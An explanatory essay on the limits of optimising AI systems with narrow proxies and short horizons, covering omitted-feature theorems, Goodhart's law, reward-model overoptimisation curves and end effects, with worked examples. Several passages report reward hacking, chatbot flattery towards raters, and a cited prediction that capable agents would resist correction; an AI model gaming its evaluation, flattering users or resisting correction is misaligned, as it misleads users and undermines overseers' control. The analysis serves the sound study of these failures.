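# The limits of narrow, short-horizon optimisation in AI systems on open-ended problems

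## A fixed objective, a fixed horizon and everything else held constant

Optimisation means choosing, from a set of options, the one that scores highest on some measure. A navigation app shows the route with the shortest travel time, and a lender's software picks the loan terms with the highest expected profit. *Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) describes optimisation formally as taking a set M of options and a score f, and picking an x in M such that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every m in M.

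AI systems depend on optimisation both in training and in use. Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers in small steps so that a score rises or an error falls, and many finished systems then rank possible actions by another score. The method has worked extremely well, but somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as success, how far ahead to count consequences, and which parts of the world to treat as fixed. These decisions cause almost no problems in a chess program, because the rules of chess settle them, but they cause more when a system recommends news to millions of people or helps to run a hospital.

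### The standard form

A single choice needs only a list and a score. When one decision leads to another, the options become policies, rules that assign an action to every situation the system may meet. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards and penalties, supplies the usual problem: find the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

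The objective is the sum of the rewards r_t from step 0 to step H, with each reward shrunk by a factor γ for every step of delay, averaged over chance. Computing the average requires a model of the world, which gives the probability of each next situation given the present one and the system's action. Some systems have no explicit model and learn from a simulator or from live experience instead. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, points out that maximising this objective is an instance of maximising expected utility, an old principle of decision theory. The designer fixes the reward, the horizon and the model.

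The rewards added up in this way are the *objective*, which engineers build or train the system to maximise. The objective may or may not match the *true value*, which is what the people concerned care about, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. Often the objective is a *proxy*, a measurable objective that stands in for the true value, as clicks stand in for interest and exam marks for learning. An *omitted feature* is an aspect of the world that affects the true value but does not appear in the proxy, such as a pupil's curiosity when the proxy is exam marks.

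The *horizon* is the period over which consequences count towards the objective. H cuts it off abruptly, whereas the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for progressively less. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats a common rule of thumb that puts the *effective horizon* at 1/(1−γ) steps, or about 100 steps when γ is 0.99. The rule is rough, since with equal rewards at every step some 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond that point. The horizon's length in real time depends on the length of a step. Murphy notes that for a controller that acts every tenth of a second, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to two seconds. Setting γ to 0 gives *myopic optimisation*, in which the system chooses each action for its immediate reward alone.

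Letting the horizon H run to infinity can leave an agent with no reward at all, as Hutter (2006) shows with a small example in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*. The agent receives nothing until it chooses to collect a one-time reward, which is (k−1)/k if it collects at cycle k. Waiting always makes the reward slightly larger. With a lifetime of m cycles, the best plan is to collect at the last one. As m grows without limit, the best plan becomes waiting for ever, and the agent receives nothing. Discounting avoids this, but Hutter argues that it doesn't remove the need to choose a horizon, because γ sets one, and for every such horizon some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess. The choice can also change which action is best. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, describe a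 problem with three possible actions in which a short fixed horizon, a discounted infinite one and a long-run average each favour a different action.

The model determines what can change in response to the system. A *held-constant variable* is something the optimisation treats as unchanging, although it may respond to what the system does. Online advertising is an ordinary example. Murphy describes a standard treatment, the contextual bandit, in which the system sees which web page a user is on, picks an ad, and counts a click as success. In this kind of model, the next situation does not depend on the action, so the ad cannot alter what the user will want, trust or visit tomorrow. Once the system has learned which ads people click, myopic optimisation is exactly right within the model, because no action has a later effect to neglect. The short horizon and the static model make each other's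 flaws harder to see, and lengthening the horizon alone would change nothing.

### Carissimo and Korecki's three limits

Carissimo and Korecki, who work in computational social science at ETH Zurich, ask when people should distrust optimisation, especially in social systems. They offer a framework and illustrate it with cases, but run no experiments of their own. They group the difficulties with optimisation by where they arise.

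Their "object limit" concerns the quality of the model. Physicists' models of particles match some measurements to twelve decimal places, whereas a correlation above 0.5 counts as strong in studies that relate IQ to success in life. The limit is easy to overlook because the calculation returns a highest-scoring option even when the model is poor. More computing power may not help. They cite a 2017 result by Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer that, for some classes of functions, the sampled data do not contain enough information to optimise from.

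The objective limit is that optimisation needs a score but cannot supply one. Suppose a shopper wants both apples and oranges but refuses to compare their value. If the shopper can afford five of each, calculation can rule out four apples and five oranges, but it cannot choose between five of each and one apple with nine oranges. The combinations that cannot be ruled out this way form what economists call the Pareto front, and choosing among them requires a judgement about what matters. This limit is hardly special to optimisation, since a committee also has to get its values from somewhere. But optimisation also requires those values to be expressed as numbers, and Carissimo and Korecki worry that people will come to prefer whichever models and goals meet that requirement.

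The process limit arises when optimising something changes it. Their example is the SAT, the American university admission test. Once the score matters, students study the format of the test, some cheat, and those whose families can pay for tutoring gain an advantage, so the score starts to track wealth as well as skill. The standard form can account for part of this, because a designer who foresees the coaching can model it as another consequence of the policy. Responses that nobody foresaw are left out, and in those cases the process limit is hard to tell apart from a bad model.

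### Whether any horizon is sure to be long enough

*Limits of Optimization* uses the word horizon in two different terms. The *optimisation horizon* N is the number of steps the model runs before the optimisation has to return an answer. N limits how much of the model's behaviour can be observed, whereas H limits how much of it counts, though behaviour that appears only after N cannot inform the choice, whatever the value of H. The *model horizon* is a boundary on which causes the model includes. A city is an open system, which means outside influences keep acting on it, and a modeller has to exclude some of them to keep the problem manageable. Anything past the boundary has no effect on the optimisation, however much it affects the city.

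Carissimo and Korecki argue that for some systems no horizon N is sure to be long enough. N must be finite, because an optimisation is useful only if it ends, but it should also leave time for all the behaviour that matters to appear. If a system is *computationally irreducible*, no formula gives its state at step n, and the only way to find that state is to go through the steps before it. Such a system may have some behaviour b, and nobody can name in advance an N that is certain to be long enough for b to appear. An option that looks best over N steps may turn out badly once b appears, so it is a fallacy to call that option optimal in all cases.

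The argument for irreducibility relies on Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), who prove in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that, under a suitable formal definition, nothing computes the nth state faster than running the simulation. Finding that definition took some work because, as *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out, the intuitive version would exclude a system that can be predicted only by following steps almost identical to the real ones, and such a system plainly should count.

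However, the theorem is only about speed. It rules out learning what happens at step 10,000 faster than by running all 10,000 steps, but it doesn't establish whether anything important happens after that. A process with no shortcut could still be certain to show b within its first thousand steps. To conclude that no N is safe, one must also assume that no bound on when b appears is available. Carissimo and Korecki do not prove this; they write only that such a system "may" have such a behaviour. Hutter's remark about chess makes a different claim, that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Each task could still have a horizon that is long enough. In practice, designers who cannot calculate how a social system will develop can seldom show that the period they chose is long enough, and this weaker conclusion is probably enough to cause trouble.

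Some of the larger claims in *Limits of Optimization* depend on a dispute in metaphysics. Carissimo and Korecki use "computationalism" to mean the view that everything in the universe is fundamentally computation, which would seem to imply that a perfect model of any phenomenon exists in principle. If so, more knowledge and computing power could fix an inaccurate model or a tight boundary; otherwise, some phenomena have no complete model. The dispute also bears on their assertion that moral choice is not calculation, and on their suspicion that systems that only optimise cannot reach human-like intelligence. The rest of their case does not depend on it. They explicitly grant computationalism in their argument about N, and whether or not it is true, today's models of schools and economies are inaccurate, somebody has to choose the score, and exams change how students study.

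### Open-ended problems and open-ended systems

An *open-ended problem* is one where either the possible solutions or the standard of success can't be fully written down in advance. An assistant faces such a problem when a head teacher asks it to improve a school, but a route planner working on a fixed map does not.

The planner has a finite set of sensible routes, one number to compare them by and a natural end at arrival. It holds the other drivers constant, which is harmless as long as few of them follow the same advice. At the school, nobody can list all the options, because the best one may be something no school has tried. Staff and parents disagree over whether success means marks, attendance, contented children or what the pupils are doing at thirty, and some will know what they wanted only when they see it. They also react to every change. To put the problem into the standard form,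 somebody has to choose an objective, such as average marks next summer, and hold constant the staff, the intake and the pupils' own reasons for learning. The resulting problem is well-posed, but its solution may not answer the head teacher's question.

AI researchers also apply the word "open-ended" to systems. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended to an observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer tries to predict each product from earlier ones. The system is novel if, however much of the sequence the observer has seen, for any future product there is a later one with a larger expected prediction error from the same observations. It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always lowers the expected error on a given future product.

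A television showing random noise meets only the learnability condition. Once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, later frames get no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, what it shows is novel, but the observer can't use the old channels to predict the next.

A system can keep producing things that are new to people even when its problem is closed and its objective is fixed. AlphaGo played Go, a game with written rules and a definite winner, and its goal of winning never changed. Hughes and colleagues still count it as open-ended, because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players but that they could study and learn from. They add that the rules of the game made the search tractable, and that this kind of self-play cannot by itself make discoveries that combine insights from distant fields. Under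 their definition, a system can also be open-ended for only a limited time. AdA, an agent that learned from a space of 25 billion simulated task variants, kept acquiring surprising abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

People can also give an open-ended problem to a system that is not open-ended. Hughes and colleagues classed the foundation models of 2024 as such systems. They reasoned that developers had typically trained these large models on a fixed body of data, so an observer who had fully modelled the data would stop being surprised by the models. They conceded that periodic retraining and new material in the prompt weaken this argument.

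### The right objective and the right way to search

Carissimo and Korecki's objective limit covers two problems that other writers often conflate. The objective can be wrong, in that a high score is not what people want, or it can be right but guide the search poorly.

Students and tutors are good at raising SAT scores, but the score is not the skill. A robot learning to walk, an example Carissimo and Korecki take from evolutionary computation, has the opposite problem. Its designers want it to cover distance and reward it for doing so, but the search goes badly. At first, falling on its face carries the robot further than standing still, so it counts as progress, while bending the legs earns nothing, even though a steady gait requires it. Bending the legs is a *stepping stone*, an intermediate result that scores poorly itself but makes a better result reachable. Distance is here a *deceptive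 objective*, one whose score falls, or fails to rise, along the path to the best solution.

Fixing a faulty search may not fix a faulty objective. Rewarding the robot for novelty, as Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman have proposed, might get it walking, but the same approach would not help a university whose entrance test measures the wrong thing. One way to tell the two faults apart is to imagine that the search finds the highest-scoring result. If the people concerned would be unhappy with that result, the objective is at fault, and if they would be delighted with it but the system never gets near it, the search is at fault. Too short a horizon is a fault in the objective. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats the discount factor γ as part of the objective, so a system with the right reward but too small a γ is maximising the wrong quantity,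 and a more powerful optimiser will only maximise that quantity more exactly.

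## What happens to the things the objective leaves out

A head teacher who asks an AI system to raise marks also wants curious pupils and staff who don't resign. The system may not leave these omitted features roughly as they were when it raises the marks. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a small mathematical model to show why.

### A world with limited resources

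In the model, the state of the world is a list of n numbers, one for each feature that people care about. Each feature has a lower bound. A cost function c maps the list to one number, and a state s is possible only if c(s) ≤ 0. Because c rises whenever any feature rises, time, money or attention that goes to one feature is unavailable for the others. The true value of a state also rises with every feature. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only k of the features, where k < n. The system then changes the world gradually, staying within the possible states, until the proxy is as high as possible.

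Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a platform that ranks posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. As the system optimises, the true value rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. Putting any other pair of features in the proxy also ends in a loss.

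When the system settles where the proxy is at its maximum, every omitted feature must be at its floor. If one of them, say well-being, were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on well-being. That would free some attention, which the system could use to increase ad revenue. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

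The proof requires every omitted feature to use some of the resource that the proxy's features need. If well-being used none of that resource, or if it helped to raise revenue, the system would gain nothing by lowering it. The proof doesn't require the true value to rise with the features in the proxy, as the philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The theorem therefore also covers a proxy that people chose only because it used to correlate with what they wanted. One of Neth's examples is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Research improves at first, but eventually the staff save time by being less original and publish many variations of the same paper.

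However, the best outcome sometimes has an omitted feature at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that such an outcome "may not even be suboptimal", and Neth gives an example. Suppose two features, x and y, cannot be negative and must satisfy x + y ≤ 5. The true value is x + 2y, but the proxy is y alone. The system ends at y = 5 and x = 0, which also maximises the true value, because a unit of y uses as much of the shared limit as a unit of x and is worth twice as much.

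### A worked example

Neth has another two-feature example in which leaving something out does matter. The features are happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can go below zero, the resource constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the true value is x + y. The best possible state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

Neth does not specify the system's route. The table shows one natural route from (3, 3), where the system uses up the spare resources first and cuts y only when it has to.

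| State (x, y) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| (4.20, 0.70) | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The first step in raising the proxy brings the true value close to its maximum. After that, raising the proxy further lowers the true value, which is called *proxy failure*. The trade-off between x and y also gets worse, because each extra unit of x uses more of the resource than the one before. Over the last two rows, x gains a twentieth of a unit while y loses more than two thirds of one.

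If the system starts from (2, 2) instead, the true value is initially 4. The system can raise x to 4 without changing y, which brings the true value to 6. From there it follows the same path down to 4.25. Proxy failure erases most of the gain, but the true value still ends slightly higher than it began. The constraint, the proxy and the final state are the same in both cases, and only the starting point differs.

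### When the omission does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition that guarantees harm, which Neth calls *Compactness*. It requires that, for every level of true value, the set of states that reach that level and satisfy the resource constraint, ignoring the floors, is closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who keeps moving in one direction must eventually drop below the chosen level or run out of resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds exactly when, for every proxy that leaves something out and every level of true value, a low enough floor under an omitted feature makes full optimisation end below that level.

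The happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness. If the minimum allowed value of beauty (y) falls from 0 to −10, the system will reduce beauty to −10 to raise happiness (x) from 4.25 to 4.32, even though the true value drops to about −5.7.

Neth finds this condition too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it describes what would happen if the floors were low, and they may not be. The start from (2, 2) satisfies Compactness, but the floor at zero stops the decline before it becomes a net loss. The condition is too strong because it excludes any true value that has a lower limit. Suppose people convert the total x + y into a score between 0 and 1 with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^{−(x+y)}). The ranking of states doesn't change, and the proxy still leads to the same corner. But every state now scores above 0, so the set of states scoring at least 0 includes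 everything the resource constraint allows. That set has no lower bound, so Compactness fails.

Neth proposes two other conditions, which take the floors as they are. *Minimal Balance* holds if every possible state with the highest true value has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Since maximising the proxy sends all the omitted features to their floors, it can't reach any of these states. When Minimal Balance holds, people may still end up better or worse off than before. It holds in the example from either starting point, including (2, 2), where maximising the proxy brings a small gain.

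*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature starts above its floor and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting point. Full optimisation must then end in a loss. The condition holds from (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25. It fails from (2, 2), because 4.25 is more than 4. The condition depends only on how states rank from better to worse, so converting the total to an S-shaped score doesn't affect it.

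Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The theorem shows that the omitted features fall to their minimum values, and the condition adds that this would be worse than what people have now. The condition is useful because people can often judge whether it holds. The head teacher can't write down everything that makes a school good, but can probably say whether record marks would make up for pupils losing all interest in learning.

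Neth also suggests measuring the damage. In the example, maximising the proxy gives 2.39 less than the best possible state, so finding the true value and maximising it instead would be worth a sacrifice of up to that much. Compared with doing nothing, maximising the proxy loses 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 when starting from (2, 2).

All of these results describe where the system eventually settles, but not how long it takes to get there. They also don't guarantee that the true value rises at first, since it can fall from the first step even when Actual Balance holds. In the table, a system that stopped after one step would have done very well, which is why Neth's remedies include stopping once the true value starts to fall.

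### Agents that follow the proxy only in part

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system has no goal except the proxy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study an agent that follows its evaluation only partly. The agent divides limited effort among several kinds of quality, with diminishing returns to each, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goal, drives the agent's behaviour. If a kind of quality has true weight w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the agent behaves as if its weight were λr + (1−λ)w. For qualities that the evaluation doesn't cover, the first term is missing, which leaves a weight of (1−λ)w.

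Wang and Huang prove that, for any λ above zero, the agent divides its effort suboptimally and never gives the uncovered qualities more effort than it should. They conclude that reward hacking, or scoring highly in a way the designer would reject, is a structural feature of optimisation under limited evaluation that no patch will remove.

The proof doesn't show that the damage is large. Suppose two qualities are equally important, the evaluation covers one of them with the correct weight, and quality grows with the square root of effort. When λ is 0.5, the uncovered quality gets 20 per cent of the effort instead of the half it should get, but the true value is only about 5 per cent below its maximum. When λ is 0.9, the uncovered quality gets 1 per cent of the effort, and the true value is about 23 per cent below its maximum. The omitted-feature theorem describes the extreme case, where λ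 is 1.

Measuring every quality would not solve the problem, because a quality can also suffer when the evaluation gives it too little weight. Wang and Huang explain flattery by chatbots this way. Human raters find it hard to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing wrong one, so the evaluation gives satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy.

### Why strong optimisation finds the overrated options

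A proxy with errors in it can be perfectly serviceable for someone who uses it casually. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that helps to explain why the same proxy becomes dangerous in a thorough search. Let f be the true value and f̂ the proxy. Let x* be the option that is really best, and x̂* the one with the highest proxy score. The regret, or the value lost by choosing with the proxy, satisfies

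$$f(x^*)-f(\hat{x}^*)\;\le\;\inf_{x}\Big([f(x^*)-f(x)]+[f(x)-\hat f(x)]\Big)+\sup_{x}\Big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\Big)$$

Here "inf" means the smallest value over all the options and "sup" the largest. The infimum is small as long as there is one good option that the proxy doesn't underrate by much. The supremum is the proxy's largest overestimate, so it is small only if the proxy doesn't overrate any option by much.

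Suppose a system chooses among a thousand plans. The best is worth 10, and the proxy scores it correctly, but the proxy also gives a score of 11 to a plan that is worth 2. The system will choose that plan and lose 8. Underestimates of the other 998 plans do no harm, however large they are. The bound gives the same loss, since the infimum is 10 − 11 = −1 and the largest overestimate is 9, which add up to 8. A weaker optimiser that looked at ten plans at random would have a 1 per cent chance of coming across the overrated one.

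The bound is a worst case, so the actual loss may be smaller. Buckman and colleagues argue that the loss on real tasks often comes close to the bound. They study systems that learn from a fixed set of recorded data and can't try anything out. Most tasks have a great many bad policies and only a few good ones, and the data contain little information about most policies. Some estimates of how well a policy performs will therefore be much too high, and the policy with the highest estimate is likely to be one of the many bad ones.

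When a proxy omits features, the overrated options cluster near the top of its ranking, whereas random error scatters them throughout it. In the happiness and beauty example, the system has already removed nearly all the y from the states with the highest x.

### Overoptimisation curves

The first careful measurements of this effect in language models came from OpenAI. Developers commonly train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model is thus a proxy for people's preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how well the answers satisfy the true preferences as optimisation continues. Asking people thousands of times would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained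 smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then tracked the scores from both the gold model and the smaller ones.

They optimised either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. To measure the amount of optimisation they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 6. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score R followed these formulas:

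$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets the rate at which overoptimisation reduces it. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which takes four times the divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more data both improved gold scores. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

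*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The main gap that remained was the effect of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the language model may move by a divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

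$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

While K is small, the limit on movement restricts the gain. Once K passes roughly log M, the comparisons no longer contain enough information to tell the remaining good answers apart, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. A developer should therefore increase K very slowly, with the logarithm of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises √log M by only about 40 per cent.

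Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. With noise-free labels, the square-root-log curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. With noisy labels it explained about 95 to 96 per cent, and for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm did about as well. No people took part here either. The researchers also used the gold score to find each peak, and a developer working with real human preferences doesn't have that score. Their rule is a useful guide to how the budget should grow with the data, but it doesn't give the exact stopping point.

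### Whether severe proxy failure is the default

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that severe proxy failure is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI systems if developers keep optimising them, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

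Their argument starts from the claim that a gap between what developers want and what they get is unavoidable. Training never produces exactly the model that the objective calls for, because data, computing power and network size are all finite. The objective also never captures everything the developers care about. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish their conclusion, because a proxy can have such a gap and still be worth maximising.

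Optimising a proxy too strongly can be counterproductive if very large errors are common enough. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the proxy as the true value plus an error, and ask what happens as one keeps only the options with higher and higher proxy scores. The answer depends largely on the tails of the two distributions, which describe how often extreme values occur. If huge errors are much more common than huge true values, an extremely high score is probably due to a huge error, so selecting for high scores means selecting for errors. With such heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 to the true value becomes counterproductive for selecting any group smaller than the top 14 per cent. If the errors follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare,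 the proxy becomes less useful only very slowly as selection gets stricter.

Maier and colleagues go too far in inferring that developers can avoid severe failure only if the error has a thinner tail than the true value. Gao and colleagues had already shown that if the true value and the error are independent and both normal, the expected true value keeps rising with the proxy, even when the error varies more than the true value. They concluded that simple random noise couldn't explain why their own curves turned down. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and still find that optimisation keeps helping when the distributions are normal and the error varies less than the true value. Their only severe case, in which the true value falls towards its minimum, is a constructed example with heavy-tailed errors that are largest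 where the true value is smallest. In that example, a thinner error tail makes the true value fall faster, so the link between error and value matters as well as the thickness of the tail.

Heavy-tailed error has a milder effect when it is independent of the true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the tail of such an error is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, extreme selection leaves the true value, on average, no better or worse than it was before selection.

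Maier and colleagues expect thick tails because human preferences are complex, so the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy doesn't constrain. But many small, independent errors add up to something close to a normal distribution, so for the tails to be thick, the errors would have to be very uneven in size or move together. The omitted-feature model gives a better reason to worry, because a shared resource links error to value in a way that makes things worse. The severity then depends on how far the omitted features can fall, and Actual Balance is the condition to check.

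There is little direct evidence on whether the errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores mostly looked thin-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with extremely high scores. Using the best string 1 per cent of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35, more than twice that of picking the best of 1,000 answers, and raised the average score by a negligible 0.026. This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but they are small and old by the standards of 2026. Kwa and colleagues also measured the scores, not the errors, and they think the errors are probably not independent of the true value.

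Maier and colleagues add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true value. The overoptimisation curves partly support this, since Gao and colleagues could predict where the gold score would peak only because they had a gold score to fit their formulas to. A developer can collect new human ratings during training and stop when they fall, but those ratings are another proxy and may leave out the same things. The difficulty of finding a breaking point is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make a severe one more likely to exist.

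They also predict that capable agents in this condition would resist correction, leading to an irreversible loss of control. That prediction depends on the additional premise that agents with very different goals will all tend to preserve themselves and gather resources. Even without that prediction, the word "default" is stronger than the mathematics supports. The theorems show that severe proxy failure is possible and identify what would produce it, but nobody has yet measured whether the errors in today's largest systems are of that kind.

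## Effects that arrive after the horizon ends

An objective can include everything people care about and still mislead a system if its horizon is too short. Designers limit how far ahead rewards count by discounting later rewards, by *truncation*, or by both. Truncation alone counts rewards at full weight up to a fixed step T and ignores the rest.

A steep discount rate has almost the same effect as a cut-off. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the optimisation models behind long-term energy plans and gives the example of a €1,000 cost in 2050 as seen from 2010. It counts as €671 at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, €142 at 5 per cent and €22 at 10 per cent. Rates between 2 and 10 per cent are common in these models, so a planner can give mid-century effects almost no weight by changing one contested number.

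### An assistant that skips upkeep

Suppose an AI assistant has 10 hours a week to look after a company's software. It spends x hours on fixes that users notice and y hours on upkeep, such as tidying the code, with x + y = 10. Its output for the week is k·x, where k is the condition of the software and starts at 1. At the end of each week, k is multiplied by 0.9 + 0.02y, but it cannot exceed 1. Five hours of upkeep therefore keep k steady, and a week with none reduces it by a tenth.

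If the assistant spends all its time on fixes, its weekly output is 10, then 9, then 8.1 and so on, and the total never exceeds 100 however long it works. If it splits its time evenly, it produces 5 every week for as long as it runs.

| Weeks counted | All fixes, total output | Even split, total output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.4 | 20 |
| 12 | 71.8 | 60 |
| 16 | 81.5 | 80 |
| 17 | 83.3 | 85 |
| 52 | 99.6 | 260 |

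The even split produces more per week from week 8, but its total does not overtake that of all fixes until week 17. An objective that stops at week 12 favours all fixes, which produces 20 per cent more over those 12 weeks. By that measure the choice is correct, and a more powerful optimiser would make it too. The net loss comes entirely from later weeks, which the objective does not count. Someone who inspected the software at week 12 would find that k had fallen to 0.28, but k affects the total only through output, and most of the output lost to that fall would come after week 12.

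With discounting and no cut-off, the two totals are

$$\text{all fixes: }\frac{10}{1-0.9\gamma}\qquad\qquad\text{even split: }\frac{5}{1-\gamma}$$

The all-fixes plan wins only if the discount factor γ is below 10/11, an effective horizon of 11 weeks. At γ = 0.9 it wins by 52.6 to 50, and at γ = 0.95 it loses by 69 to 100. The threshold is lower than 17 weeks because discounting still gives some weight to the weeks beyond the effective horizon, where the even split is far ahead.

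### Stopping upkeep before a known end date

An assistant that knows the end date and can change its split each week can do better than either of these plans. If the end date is 20 weeks away, the best plan is to split the time evenly for 13 weeks and then do only fixes for the last seven. That produces 117 instead of 100 and leaves k at 0.48. While k is 1, an hour of upkeep gives up one unit of output and saves 0.02 of k, so it raises the total only if a full unit of k can still produce more than 50 before the end. A full unit of k can produce 52 in seven weeks of fixes, but only 47 in six. Moving the end date to week 200 would only delay the point at which the assistant stops doing upkeep.

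Operations researchers call such distortions *end effects*. Energy models that ignore everything after the horizon count the full cost of a power station built near the end, but only a few years of its use. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues explain that this favours gas turbines, which are cheap to build and expensive to run, over wind, solar and hydropower. The same problem affects stored energy. *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight* (2025) points out that a planner with a finite number of stages has no reason to keep energy beyond the last one, and would empty the store.

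Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, produced an end effect in a simulated one-legged robot. They rewarded it for moving forward within 300 steps and gave it the remaining time as an input. It learned to hop efficiently and then, just before time ran out, to throw itself forward in what they call a "photo finish", which would have made it fall over if the simulation had continued. A robot trained without the time input did not learn the dive. Discounting alone gives no reason for a final sprint either, because the future looks equally long from every week, so the assistant that starts with k at 1 either maintains the software indefinitely or never does.

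One remedy is to plan for longer than the plan will be followed and discard the end. The *decision horizon* is the shortest horizon that guarantees that the end date doesn't affect the first choice. In the upkeep example it is eight weeks. If the assistant makes an eight-week plan every Monday and carries out only the first week, it will keep doing upkeep indefinitely, even though each plan ends with seven weeks of neglect. If it planned only seven weeks ahead, it would never do any upkeep.

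A longer window helps only if the model includes the right causes. Energy models with long foresight tend to delay building a technology whose price is projected to fall. In reality, the price often falls because people build the technology, but most models assume the same fall however much is built, which causes errors mainly in the distant future. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues identified only 14 studies out of 308 that modelled the effect of building on price.

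Another remedy is to put a value on the state that the system leaves behind. Pardo and colleagues write the value of a state s at step t as

$$v(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[G_{t:T}+\gamma^{\,T-t}\,v(S_T)\right]$$

where G_{t:T} is the discounted reward up to the cut-off T and v(S_T) is the system's own estimate of what the state at the cut-off is worth. With this change, a robot that trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million, or about two hours. Short experience can thus teach long-run behaviour, provided that the estimate of v is reliable. That requires the system to have explored what follows from states like the one at the cut-off.

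Energy modellers do something similar when they give a power station a *salvage value* for its remaining years. According to Ruiz Manuel and colleagues, the few studies that have tested such corrections find that they reduce end effects without removing them. The upkeep example suggests why. With a final credit of 30·k, the assistant still neglects upkeep for the last four weeks, and it continues to the end only if the credit is above 50·k. Setting the right credit requires a rough estimate of what k will be worth later, and designers often choose a short horizon to avoid making that estimate.

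### Credit for late results

Designers have practical reasons to keep horizons short. Long plans take more computation, and an online platform can't wait years to learn whether a change to its ranking was a good idea. Some safety researchers also favour myopic training as a safeguard. But even a designer with plenty of time and computing power faces the problem of *credit assignment*, or working out which of many earlier actions contributed to a late result.

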